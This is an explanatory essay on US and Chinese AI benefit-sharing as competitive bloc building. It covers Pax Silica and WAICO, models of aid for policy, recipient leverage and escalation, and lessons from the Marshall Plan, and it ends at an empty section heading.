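# AI benefit-sharing as bloc building between the United States and China

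## What AI benefit-sharing is, and the two coalitions of 2026

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and both offer other countries a share of what they have. American officials may tell a government with cheap electricity and no large AI company of its own that it can have advanced American chips for a data centre on its soil. Chinese officials may point it to models that its ministries and firms can download for free and run on their own machines. In return, the United States wants reliable partners in the supply chains for chips and minerals, and wants them to keep away from the rival organisation that China has founded. China wants members for that organisation. The government has to work out what each offer would commit it to, and whether it can take both.

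Kazakhstan has so far declined to choose between the two coalitions. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), the country's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai for the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads. Kazakhstan hopes to gain manufacturing jobs and technology partnerships from Pax Silica, and a voice in setting AI standards from WAICO. Diplomats call this hedging, which means keeping working ties with both superpowers to avoid depending on either. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the reporters that "everyone is hedging" and that Kazakhstan's position was very precarious.

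Such offers are one kind of AI benefit-sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines the term as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the economic and wider social benefits of AI. The definition covers both a charity that pays for a crop-disease app in Kenya and a superpower that sells chips on easy terms to a country whose support it wants. Below, "transfer" means one concrete benefit of this kind, and "donor" means the superpower behind it, even when the transfer is a sale.

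Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for benefit-sharing. The first is growth, since AI could raise incomes and improve health care and schooling in poor countries. But it may spread slowly there because about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and in January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs without undue outside control. A state whose hospitals and tax office run on foreign AI has little say in how that AI develops.

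The remaining motive is geopolitical and serves the donor's own interests. A donor can make access to AI conditional on safety rules, use it to calm a rival that fears losing the AI race, or trade it for diplomatic support. Dennis and colleagues give the example of American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which work only if countries such as Japan and the Netherlands enforce them too. Sharing AI with a country is one way to get it to cooperate.

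These motives can conflict. Dennis and colleagues point out that a recipient's dependence on a donor's AI is a failure by the standard of self-determination but quite possibly a success by the standard of geopolitics. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) goes further and argues that rivalry between the United States and China crowds out the other aims. Wiaterek and Snoeij write that fair distribution barely influences decisions and that benefit-sharing is becoming a contest for influence, much like foreign aid. They think benefit-sharing may matter more for the global order than aid does, because middle-sized powers have a smaller role in supplying AI than in giving aid. They also cite global health, where poor countries have provided genetic material for research but seldom received a fair share of the resulting medicines.

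Wiaterek and Snoeij made this argument by analogy in April 2025, before either coalition existed. The analogy does not rule out the opposite outcome. Two donors competing for the same country may each offer more than either would alone, and Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India's huge market might let it set terms. Whether rivalry hurts or helps recipient countries is therefore an empirical question that depends on how much they can extract from the competing donors.

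### What a donor can give, and what it can take back

Dennis and colleagues divide what a donor can share into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. These categories are too broad for analysing bargaining, because chips and training courses both count as development resources but give a donor that wants something in return very different options. It matters more whether the donor can keep others from getting the same benefit, whether it can withdraw the benefit later, and how much each additional recipient costs. The six main transfers are compared on these terms below. "Compute" means the chips and data centres on which AI runs. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

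| Transfer | Whom the donor can exclude | Whether the donor can withdraw it | Cost to the donor per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the recipient's country | Any country, through export licences, though smugglers get some through | Hardly: installed chips stay, but the donor can stop support and later deliveries | High, as each chip serves one site; a sale can cover the cost |
| Remote cloud access to compute | Any customer | Yes, at once | Medium: capacity and electricity for as long as the service runs |
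| Access to a frontier model over the internet | Any country or customer, though some users get round the block | Yes, at once | Low at first, rising with use |
| Open weights | Nobody, after public release | Not the released version; the donor can withhold the next one | Close to nothing; recipients pay for their own compute |
| Training of people | Anyone it does not invite | Not the skills; it can cancel future places | Modest: teaching, travel and stipends |
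| Money | Any country | Not what the recipient has spent; it can stop later instalments | The sum itself, or less for a loan |

The sharpest contrast is between chips and open weights. Chips are scarce, and each one installed in Astana is one fewer for Texas. Training a model is expensive. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a forecast of up to $1 billion for a single training run by 2027. Once the model is trained, however, publishing the weights costs the developer about as much for one country as for 150. A donor of open weights can therefore reach everyone quickly but can't reserve them for its friends, whereas a donor of chips can choose who gets them, and has to, because there aren't enough for everyone.

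García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, applies the same distinction to the rivalry as a whole, arguing that policy can separate hardware supply chains but that software spreads between the two sides too easily for a clean break to be possible. Even the capabilities of closed models may spread. American officials and companies accuse China of large-scale "distillation", which means extracting a model's capabilities from its answers, but China denies this.

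A donor can bargain only with what a recipient cannot get elsewhere, which seriously limits its leverage. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that benefit-sharing may be redundant because the market spreads AI anyway; by the time they wrote, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open Llama models. A donor cannot expect a country's vote at the United Nations in return for a model that anyone can download for free. But they also describe how a powerful state could create leverage by placing new controls on technology that trade would otherwise have spread, then offering to relax them for countries that sign an agreement.

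Few transfers are worth much on their own. Chips need engineers, electricity and data, and a model is little use to people without an internet connection. Training helps a country less if the people it trains leave. By one count from 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there. Money is the most flexible transfer. Recipients like that flexibility, but donors may not, because a country can in principle spend one superpower's grant on the other's equipment.

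The column on withdrawal matters most for a donor that hopes to influence a recipient over many years, because the ability to withdraw a benefit lets the donor threaten to do so. Dennis and colleagues sketch how this could happen. The recipient benefits at first and builds public services on foreign AI. Once it has grown more dependent, the donor asks for some policy and hints that access might end. Suppose a finance ministry runs its tax collection on a frontier model in another country's data centres. If access stopped, the ministry would lose whatever advantage that model has over the best replacement, and it would have to pay the switching costs of rewriting its systems and retraining its staff. The ministry has reason to accept any demand that would harm it less than these two losses combined, provided it believes the threat. If it gives way early, the donor never has to cut off access,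 and an outside observer may see only two countries that agree.

This power has limits too. A donor that cuts off one customer loses the revenue and alarms the others. If a rival offers a decent substitute, the customer loses less and the threat is weaker. Governments can also anticipate a cutoff. The Jerusalem Post, in *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, reported that the US secretary of state had sent diplomats around the world talking points against the idea that American technology comes with a "kill switch". He did so in response to a backlash abroad against the Trump administration's efforts to control AI companies' models. The talking points do not show how many governments changed their plans, but the State Department evidently thought the worry common enough to need an answer. A government that shares this worry may refuse to trade something permanent, such as a military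 base or a ban on the rival's equipment, for a service that could stop next year.

Open weights protect a ministry's access to the model version already on its own servers, because no one can practically recall a model after its release. They don't guarantee access to the next version. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) mentioned in August 2026 that China was considering limits on overseas access to Chinese models, though the item is a short news digest and thin evidence for what China will do. With chips, training and money too, the donor's leverage comes from what the recipient still expects to receive, since what has already arrived is safe. Because AI models become outdated within months, that leverage could be strong.

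### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica is a non-binding coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration at the start and 25 had signed by August 2026, while 35 had signed a separate, looser AI Opportunity Statement about access to AI. The European Union also signed the declaration, on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

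WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The ministry gives WAICO's aims as cooperation on AI and global governance of it. By November it had 38 founding members. China was the first of them to ratify the agreement, EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

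A bloc here means a group of states that coordinate policy under one superpower and limit their dealings with the other. Neither coalition has been shown to be a bloc in this sense, and Kazakhstan's membership in both is the clearest reason to doubt that they are. American officials want to end such overlap. The State Department said, in a statement quoted in the Associated Press report on ABC News, that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while they take a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) described a letter, still unsent in mid-August, that would directly ask partner governments to choose. Exclusivity is a condition of this kind, requiring a recipient to stay out of the rival's coalition or avoid its technology. China publicly promotes openness. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution,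 an American think tank, said in the same report that the approaches differ because the United States already has a network of allies, while China has to court countries that are not yet committed.

Superpowers have courted other countries with economic benefits before, and most of the evidence on how this works out comes from the Cold War. The Marshall Plan, which the United States announced in 1947, paid for much of western Europe's imports and investment as it recovered from the Second World War. Comecon, the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, was a Soviet-led economic organisation that tied the communist states of eastern Europe, and later a few elsewhere, to Moscow from 1949 to 1991. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in Belgrade in 1961, brought together states that declined to join either military camp. Several of them took aid from both.

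### Alignment, leverage and escalation

Alignment is how far a country's conduct follows a superpower's wishes, which observers can check through its votes in international bodies, export controls, choice of suppliers and permission for bases. A signature on a non-binding declaration is weak evidence that transfers win alignment, and so is the loyalty of an old ally. Japan joined Pax Silica at the launch, but it has been an American ally for some seventy years, so its membership is almost no evidence of what access to chips can achieve. Better evidence would come from countries with similar leanings beforehand, if some received a transfer, others did not, and their conduct then diverged. To show lasting alignment, the difference would have to persist after the transfers ended or the other side made a matching offer.

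The countries between the two superpowers care more about leverage, the ability to get better terms by credibly threatening to refuse, leave or turn to the rival. Evidence of leverage comes from cases where a government receives an offer, turns towards the rival, and then gets a lower price or has a condition dropped. Cases where the donor walked away are equally strong evidence against it, but they are easier to miss because a deal that never happened leaves little record. A long list of deals with both sides is not enough to show leverage, because a country may attract investors for other reasons. Kazakhstan, for example, has minerals and cheap power that investors would want even if there were only one superpower.

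The third question is whether the contest makes conflict more or less likely. Escalation means a rise in the severity of a dispute, from economic retaliation through sabotage to war. There are plausible arguments both ways. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a state with a promised share of the benefits has less reason to race for them, but they also warn that sharing technology can narrow a gap and tempt a trailing state into a race it would not otherwise have entered. Showing that the contest makes conflict more likely would require evidence that disputes became more frequent or more severe where superpowers competed for partners than where they did not, and that the competition was the cause rather than another symptom of hostility. Wars between superpowers are too rare for this comparison. Tariffs, export bans and attacks on infrastructure are common enough, so most of what anyone can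 learn about AI and escalation will concern disputes short of war.

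## What theory predicts about bought alignment, recipient leverage and war

Formal models can show the conditions under which an American or Chinese offer would win a country over, and what it would cost, but they cannot settle whether Kazakhstan will stay in Pax Silica. The best-developed models come from research on foreign aid, which political scientists have long treated as a payment for policy. The seller in these models is a leader who wants to stay in office, which strongly affects the price.

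### Aid as a payment for policy

*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) describes aid as a trade of money for policy concessions. A leader stays in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support the leader cannot do without. In a military dictatorship that may be a few hundred officers and officials, and in a democracy something like half the voters. A foreign donor wants a concession that these people dislike, such as a base or a vote at the United Nations. According to AidData's *Bad Behavior, Good Politics, and Ideas*, a short guide to theories of aid, a deal is possible if the money the leader needs to keep the coalition happy despite the concession is less than the most the donor will pay.

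Leaders who answer to few people are cheaper to buy, partly because there are fewer people to compensate. Suppose a concession annoys each supporter as much as losing $100 would. A ruler with 500 key supporters can compensate them all for $50,000, while a government that depends on five million voters needs $500 million. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) points out that leaders with small coalitions also keep their support with private goods, such as contracts or cash, which they can give to exactly the people they have offended. Leaders with large coalitions rely more on public goods such as roads, which are harder to target. The model therefore predicts that poor countries with small coalitions are the most likely to get aid, but that among recipients, those with larger coalitions get more because their concessions cost more to buy. It also predicts that the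 leaders of both the donor and the recipient gain from the deal, while the recipient's citizens lose.

If this holds for AI, the kind of transfer should matter. A data-centre contract can enrich a president's allies, whereas a free model that every school can download is much less useful for paying off a few generals. The theory also suggests that bought alignment may not last, because the donor has bought a decision from one leader, and a successor with different supporters may demand different terms or refuse the deal.

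Whether autocracies are the best partners depends on what the donor wants. Ohtsuki models a choice between concessions that benefit one donor and costly joint efforts that benefit many countries. Democratic leaders are better partners for joint efforts because they have less scope to divert a donor's money to their friends, and their commitment encourages others to take part. On this reasoning, a superpower should seek autocratic partners to keep out a rival's equipment and democratic partners to establish shared safety rules.

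Recipients also use their political support to attract aid. Lundborg (1998), in *Foreign Aid and International Support as a Gift Exchange*, models American and Soviet aid from 1948 to 1979 as an exchange in which donors give money to attract that support. In the model, a donor seeking influence should favour countries with a small total GDP, while an altruist should favour those with a low GDP per person. India in those decades had a large total GDP but a very low GDP per person, so it should have appealed more to an altruist. Donors seeking influence plausibly prefer small economies because the same sum matters more to them and small states also have votes.

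As *All (geo)politics is local* (Hill, 2024) recounts, Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international relations, argued in 1962 that tacit bargains can leave each side convinced that the other has short-changed it. Open bribery at least lets both sides know the price, but disguising the bribe as development aid obscures it. Morgenthau expected aid to buy influence only where donor and recipient already shared a political outlook, and where the form of the aid reflected well on the donor's politics. A superpower that counts its partners may therefore be paying for agreement it would have had anyway.

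Some recipients may pretend to oppose a policy so that the donor pays for their support. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that the donor knows what the recipient wants. Luongo (2024), in *Playing Hard to Get*, drops that assumption and lets a friendly government pose as an unfriendly one. Suppose a policy is worth 10 to the donor, costs a truly opposed government 2 and costs a friendly one nothing. A friendly government that poses as opposed can collect 2, so it gains by posing if this causes less than 2 worth of trouble at home. The donor may pay even if it suspects a pose. Offering 2 to every government that objects leaves the donor with 8 from each, while offering nothing gives it 10 from those that are secretly friendly and nothing from the rest. If all friendly governments pose, the donor should refuse to pay only when it thinks the chance that an objecting government is posing is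 above 80 per cent.

Luongo's example is Uganda, which sat on the UN Security Council when the major powers wanted new sanctions on Iran. It hosted Iran's president three weeks before the vote, then voted for the sanctions and obtained concessions on its own security concerns. Posing can also go badly wrong, as it did when the Greek prime minister George Papandreou suggested a referendum on his country's bailout and the backlash within his own government forced him to step aside. A minister who visits Shanghai three weeks after Washington may be hedging, or may be using an easy gesture to win more concessions from a partner the government never meant to leave. An observer who counts only public gestures can't tell which, and Luongo suspects that UN votes make many recipients look less aligned with their main donor than they are.

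### Two donors and one recipient

A second donor can raise the price of a recipient's alignment. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Competition and Collaboration in Aid-for-Policy Deals* (2016) examines rival donors, and a made-up example shows why rivalry matters. Suppose a country's exclusive alignment is worth 10 to donor A and 7 to donor B, and aligning with either costs the recipient 2. If A is the only donor, it can offer 2, and the recipient just breaks even. If B can also bid, it will offer up to 7, so A has to pay 7 to win. B's competition therefore shifts 5 from A to the recipient, even though B spends nothing.

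Suppose the recipient accepts and runs its tax system and hospitals on A's chips and models. Replacing that technology would now cost it 4. B is still willing to pay 7, but the recipient would keep only 1 of that after subtracting the switching cost of 4 and the 2 that alignment costs it. A can keep the country by paying 3, which also leaves the recipient with 1 after the cost of alignment.

| Situation | What A pays | What the recipient gains |
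|---|---|---|
| A is the only donor | 2 | 0 |
| A and B bid for exclusive alignment | 7 | 5 |
| A and B collude | 2 | 0 |
| A and B bid after the recipient has adopted A's technology | 3 | 1 |

The recipient has the most leverage before adoption, so a government that foresees this can ask for more at the start. If there are two rounds of bidding and everyone foresees the lock-in, A has to pay 11 in the first round and 3 in the second. The total is 14, the same as two rounds of 7 if switching were free. A has to bid so much in the first round because B will also pay extra for a customer it expects to keep, and because the recipient would get more in the second round as B's customer, when A would still be trying to lure it away. Lock-in need not reduce what the recipient gets overall, but it moves most of the bargaining into the first contract. A ministry that signs for 7 and expects 7 again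 will get only 3 in the second round, which leaves it 4 short of the 14 it could have had. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer call this pattern "bargains then ripoffs" in their 2007 survey of research on switching costs.

The example assumes that the recipient can collect up front and that the donor trusts it not to take the money and leave, but neither assumption is safe between governments. AI may reduce the problem somewhat, because chips and models go out of date quickly and the two sides can bargain again at each replacement. But staff training and software written for one supplier's chips outlast the chips.

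Collusion would benefit both donors in the example, because it saves A 5, and A could give B part of that for standing aside. But rivals will struggle to agree on it. In *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid*, Williams models two donors that each divide a budget between two recipients. A number between −1 and 1 measures how one donor's aid affects the other's goals. At −0.5, every 4 units the rival spends in a country cancel 2 of the donor's own, so adversaries have reason to match each other's spending. Williams also shows that the division of aid that is best for the two donors together can leave one of them worse off than if they hadn't coordinated, and that donor will refuse it.

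An older line of theory predicts that donors do better by spreading out over different countries than by matching each other's aid. Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro (2026), in *Contesting Influence*, trace it to a 1976 model by Dudley and Montmarquette, in which each donor gets fewer concessions as others give to the same country. In Steinwand's *Compete or Coordinate?* (2015), the outcome depends on whether the returns to aid go to one donor, as with an exclusive base, or to all of them, as with disease control. Caiazzo and colleagues find that American aid rises where Chinese financing rises, which fits matching better than spreading out.

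Donors who want the same thing may still have to pay a lot for it. *Funding global public goods* (Bayer and Urpelainen, 2013) studies a project that benefits both donors and finds that a recipient can demand a much higher price if it expects them to pool their money. Suppose A and B both wanted a country to adopt the same controls on dangerous AI, and valued them at 10 and 7. A recipient that could set the price could ask for up to 17. The price depends as much on who makes the offer as on how many donors there are.

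Competition also weakens donors' conditions. A donor has to raise its payment by as much as a condition costs the recipient, or the rival's offer becomes the better one. Hill adds that recipients may doubt that a donor will enforce its conditions, because they know it is under pressure to outspend its rival.

### When the recipient can take from both

So far the donors have been bidding for exclusive alignment. But a country can join both coalitions, as Kazakhstan has, and the bargaining then works differently. Suppose A values its relationship with a country at 6 and B values its own at 5, whether or not the other donor is there, and each relationship costs the recipient 1. The donors no longer have to outbid each other. If they make the offers, each can pay just enough to cover the recipient's cost of 1, so the recipient gains nothing from having two donors. Hedging alone therefore doesn't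 give a country leverage. The country also has to be able to threaten to align exclusively with one side, or to sell exclusivity to the donor that wants it most.

Whether the country should sell exclusive alignment to A depends on how much B's presence reduces the relationship's value to A. If the country deals with both, the relationship is worth 6 to A and 5 to B, for a total of 9 after 2 in costs. Exclusive alignment with A is worth 10, or 8 after the same costs. Sharing therefore produces more, and to prevent it A would have to pay more than exclusivity is worth. But if A fears that its chips will leak to B, a shared relationship may be worth only 3 to A. The total from sharing then falls to 6, and exclusivity is the better bargain. A donor that can protect its technology in a country that deals with both sides thus has less reason to demand exclusivity.

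Meyer and Wesseler (2025), in *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks*, model alignment as a matter of degree. Each country chooses a point between 0, full alignment with the Soviet Union, and 1, full alignment with the United States. It has a point that it would choose if left alone, and payments pull that point towards whoever pays. In terms of odds, the formula is:

odds of siding with the US = odds without payments × (US payment)^β ÷ (Soviet payment)^β*

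The exponents β and β* measure how effective each side's payments are. If they are equal and both superpowers double their payments, the odds stay the same, but the recipient's income from the contest doubles. Two well-matched donors can therefore be expected to spend heavily without changing alignment. This isn't evidence that either donor is wasting its money, since a donor that stopped paying would lose ground.

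Payments in this model are highest where the two superpowers are about equally strong. Where one dominates, the other finds it too expensive to compete, and the dominant one has little need to pay. If one donor withdraws, the remaining donor's money buys more alignment. This gives it a reason to spend more, but also lets it get the same alignment for less. In Meyer and Wesseler's simulation of the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, the second effect is stronger in most countries, so China cuts its aid there too.

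### Dependence as power

Meyer and Wesseler's superpowers can also threaten to stop trading, and the size of the threat is the loss that a country would suffer under their sanctions. The idea goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany brought the small economies of south-eastern Europe under its influence. Hirschman argued that trade gives a state power over its partner because the state can interrupt it. That power depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how painful it would be to find a replacement. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria took only about 1 per cent of Germany's, so stopping the trade would have harmed Bulgaria far more than Germany.

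Hirschman's argument implies that generous benefit-sharing can give a donor more power than stingy benefit-sharing, because better terms leave the recipient with more to lose. The recipient therefore cannot judge the danger from the price it pays today.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, extends the argument from trade between two countries to global networks. Many of these networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut others off. Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. A country that buys little from the United States can still be exposed to American pressure if its alternatives depend on a hub that the United States controls.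 Advanced AI chips are an obvious candidate for this kind of pressure. A data centre that orders them from a factory in Taiwan may still need an American licence, because the factory relies on American designs and tools.

The usual reply is that carrying out the threat drives other partners away. Suppose A cuts off one country and extracts a concession worth 5. If ten other customers conclude they might be next, and each asks for 1 more in compensation, A loses 10 to gain 5. But a hub without a substitute can survive a lot of resentment, at least until someone builds one. And a donor that expects a substitute within a few years may use its power while it still has it.

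### How sharing could lead to war, or away from it

The security dilemma is one possible reason why a contest over third countries would make the superpowers fight. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how steps that a state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The second condition is a problem with AI, because the same data centre can serve a hospital and an air force. A superpower that supplies friendly countries with large numbers of chips may mean to win customers, but its rival may see a growing reserve of military computing power.

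Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. They also expect fear of being overtaken to grow if a state might reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, before its rival. They report doubts about how large an advantage superintelligence would give. For example, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

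*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military superiority. A rival that cannot keep pace then has reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike. The paper calls this situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by racing while the other holds back, and it races whatever it expects the other to do, whereas in a trust dilemma it most prefers that both hold back. For example, if a state values both holding back at 3, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0, it should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

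That makes verification valuable, and Katzke and Futerman think it is feasible. But their argument depends on a sudden leap in military power. They accept that if capabilities improve gradually, other states can keep up and no one gains a decisive advantage. In that case, supplying chips to Kazakhstan would be a poor reason for a pre-emptive strike, though it might still be a reason for sanctions or spying.

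Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations, set out in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), explains how the prospect of exclusion from trade can lead to war. Liberals had argued that trade makes states peaceful because they would lose its gains in a war, and realists that it makes them nervous because they depend on others. Copeland argued that both effects are real and that the outcome depends on what a dependent state expects from future trade. Suppose trade is worth 10 to a state, it would lose 5 if cut off, and its leaders expect a net gain of 2 from seizing what they need by force. If they are 90 per cent sure that trade will continue, the expected value of peace is 8.5. If they are only 30 per cent sure, it is −0.5, and war looks better. War and peace have equal expected value when they are about 47 per cent sure.

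Copeland's cases include Japan, which depended on American oil and attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, a few months after the United States cut off the supply. But Washington cut off the oil because Japan was already expanding by force, so hostility may explain both the embargo and the war. For AI, the theory suggests that the danger depends on what the excluded superpower expects. An export ban that Beijing thinks is temporary should be less dangerous than a coalition that looks designed to shut China out for good. Each third country that accepts exclusivity shrinks the rival's future market a little. The danger should fall as the excluded superpower becomes able to make its own chips, because it then has less to fear from exclusion.

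Partners can also drag a superpower into a fight. Glenn Snyder described the problem in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). An ally fears abandonment if it commits too weakly and entrapment if it commits too strongly, since a partner sure of support may pick quarrels it would otherwise avoid. But a patron can also restrain a client that needs its help. A donor of cloud access can do this easily by suspending the service in a crisis. A donor that has put a large share of its own computing power in a partner's territory is more exposed, because it might feel bound to defend the site if a neighbour threatened it, even if no treaty required it to. Whether entrapment or restraint is stronger should depend on whether the donor or the partner would lose more from ending the relationship.

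Models of technology races deal with accidents as well as war. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build a powerful AI, each of which can move faster by skimping on safety. The risk of disaster tends to rise with enmity, meaning how much worse a team considers a rival's win than its own. They also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's progress. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines the same temptation in races between states. In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager conclude that national safety standards become harder to sustain once states are racing.

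Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, which can remove the incentive to cut corners on safety. Suppose the prize is worth 100. The gap is 100 if the winner takes everything, but only 40 if the winner keeps 70 and gives the loser 30. Suppose also that cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and causes expected accident losses of 10. The expected gain from cutting corners is 20 when the gap is 100, which outweighs the losses, but only 8 when the gap is 40, which does not.

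The result holds only if the loser believes that the winner will pay. If a state intends to keep its own promise but thinks its rival is only 50% likely to do the same, it faces a gap of 55 and still does better by cutting corners, by 11 to 10. It prefers to be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to keep the promise. If both expect to break the promise, the gap returns to 100. This is a serious difficulty because a more decisive victory would leave others less able to make the winner pay.

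It also matters who receives the benefits. American and Chinese transfers go mostly to third countries, and a hospital system in Nairobi does not compensate the superpower that loses the race. If the winner of a prize worth 100 gives 30 to partners and nothing to its rival, winning is still worth 70 more than losing, and both superpowers still have reason to cut corners. Benefit-sharing that builds blocs is therefore a much weaker remedy for racing than benefit-sharing between the rivals themselves.

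### Predictions that evidence can test

These theories disagree in places, but they make several predictions that history and the record of AI deals could contradict.

- Recipients should get the best terms where the two superpowers are evenly matched and both want the country, and the terms should worsen when one of them loses interest. If countries with a single suitor do just as well, rivalry isn't the source of their leverage.
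- Governments that answer to few people should sell exclusivity sooner and more cheaply. Their alignment should also be fragile, and lapse when payments stop or the leader falls.
- A recipient's terms should get worse after it has adopted one side's technology, unless it bargained for protection beforehand. The decline should be steeper for cloud services and frontier models than for open weights, which leave the recipient with a working copy.
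- Where both superpowers raise their spending together, alignment should hardly move.
- After a donor cuts off one customer, others should diversify, but only where they can find a tolerable substitute.
- Disputes between the superpowers should sharpen when one of them comes to expect lasting exclusion. Transfers to third countries should do little to calm the rivalry, however generous they are.

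## The Marshall Plan, 1947 to 1952

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the work on Pax Silica, invoked the Marshall Plan for AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The comparison is appealing because the United States paid, western Europe recovered, and most of the countries that took the money stayed on the American side until the Cold War ended. But it is hard to show that they stayed because of the money, and the Plan also helped to divide Europe.

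### How the aid worked

Sixteen European states and the western occupation zones of Germany joined the programme, through which the United States provided about $13 billion, mostly as grants, between 1948 and 1952. Britain received about a quarter of the money and France about a fifth. *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy* (Cox and Kennedy-Pipe, 2005) cites the economist Alec Cairncross's point that American aid had already been crossing the Atlantic for most of two years when George Marshall, the secretary of state, made his offer in June 1947. The new element was Washington's attempt to link aid to the reform of European institutions.

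Europe was very short of dollars. If a French mill wanted $1 million worth of American cotton, the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Plan, paid the American seller in dollars. The mill paid in francs, which went into a French government account called a counterpart fund. The United States kept 5 per cent of those francs for its own costs and purchases. The French government could spend the rest on, for example, a power station, but only with American approval. The same aid therefore financed first an import and then an investment, and the United States had a say in both.

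This veto was weaker in practice than it sounds. The French government put much of its counterpart money into an industrial investment programme, while the British government used nearly all of its to pay off public debt. Washington accepted both uses. A donor that fears the consequences of a failed recovery can't easily block money over a disagreement about how to spend it.

Washington also made the recipients plan together. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) reports that members of Congress thought earlier aid to individual countries had vanished into a "black hole" and would approve no more of it. Sixteen governments therefore met in Paris in July 1947 as the Committee of European Economic Co-operation and drew up a joint request for about $22 billion over four years. In April 1948 they founded a permanent body, the Organisation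 for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which had to recommend how to divide the first year's aid. Because more aid for one member meant less for the others, the governments had to bargain with each other as well as with Washington.

Evgenii Varga, an economist who advised the Soviet foreign ministry, thought a joint request would put Europe in a weaker position than separate deals would. But a joint request could also have helped the Europeans, since a donor finds it harder to play governments off against each other when they have agreed on one programme.

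### Training trips and machines

The part of the Plan that most resembles technology sharing received only a tiny share of the money. Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run* describes the US Technical Assistance and Productivity Program, which paid for European managers to visit American firms and learn modern methods, and offered European firms subsidised loans to buy advanced American machines. According to UCLA Economics' *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer*, the training trips were part of an American effort to help Europe recover and to stop the spread of communism.

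The best evidence on what the programme achieved comes from Italy, where it ran from 1952 to 1958. Firms that seek help may be better run than firms that don't, so a simple comparison could overstate the programme's effect. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, avoided this problem by using an unexpected budget cut that left some Italian firms without the assistance they wanted. Giorcelli counts 6,065 eligible firms in five pilot regions.

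Firms that sent managers to the United States did better than firms excluded by the cut, and their performance kept improving for at least fifteen years. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. Firms gained more from new machines if their managers had been trained.

If the same holds for AI, chips should do more for a country that also has people who know how to use them, and the value of the training should outlast the chips. But in Italy, the training that brought the longest-lasting economic benefit was also something Washington could not take back. Giorcelli measured how firms performed, so the results don't show whether their managers became more loyal to the United States.

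Aid also seems to have worked best where it removed a specific obstacle. Giorcelli and Bianchi, in *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*, compare Italian provinces that received different amounts of reconstruction money. Farm output rose more in provinces that could modernise more of their infrastructure, and most for perishable crops, which suffer when roads are bad. More industrial firms opened in those provinces too.

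### Whether the Plan rebuilt Europe

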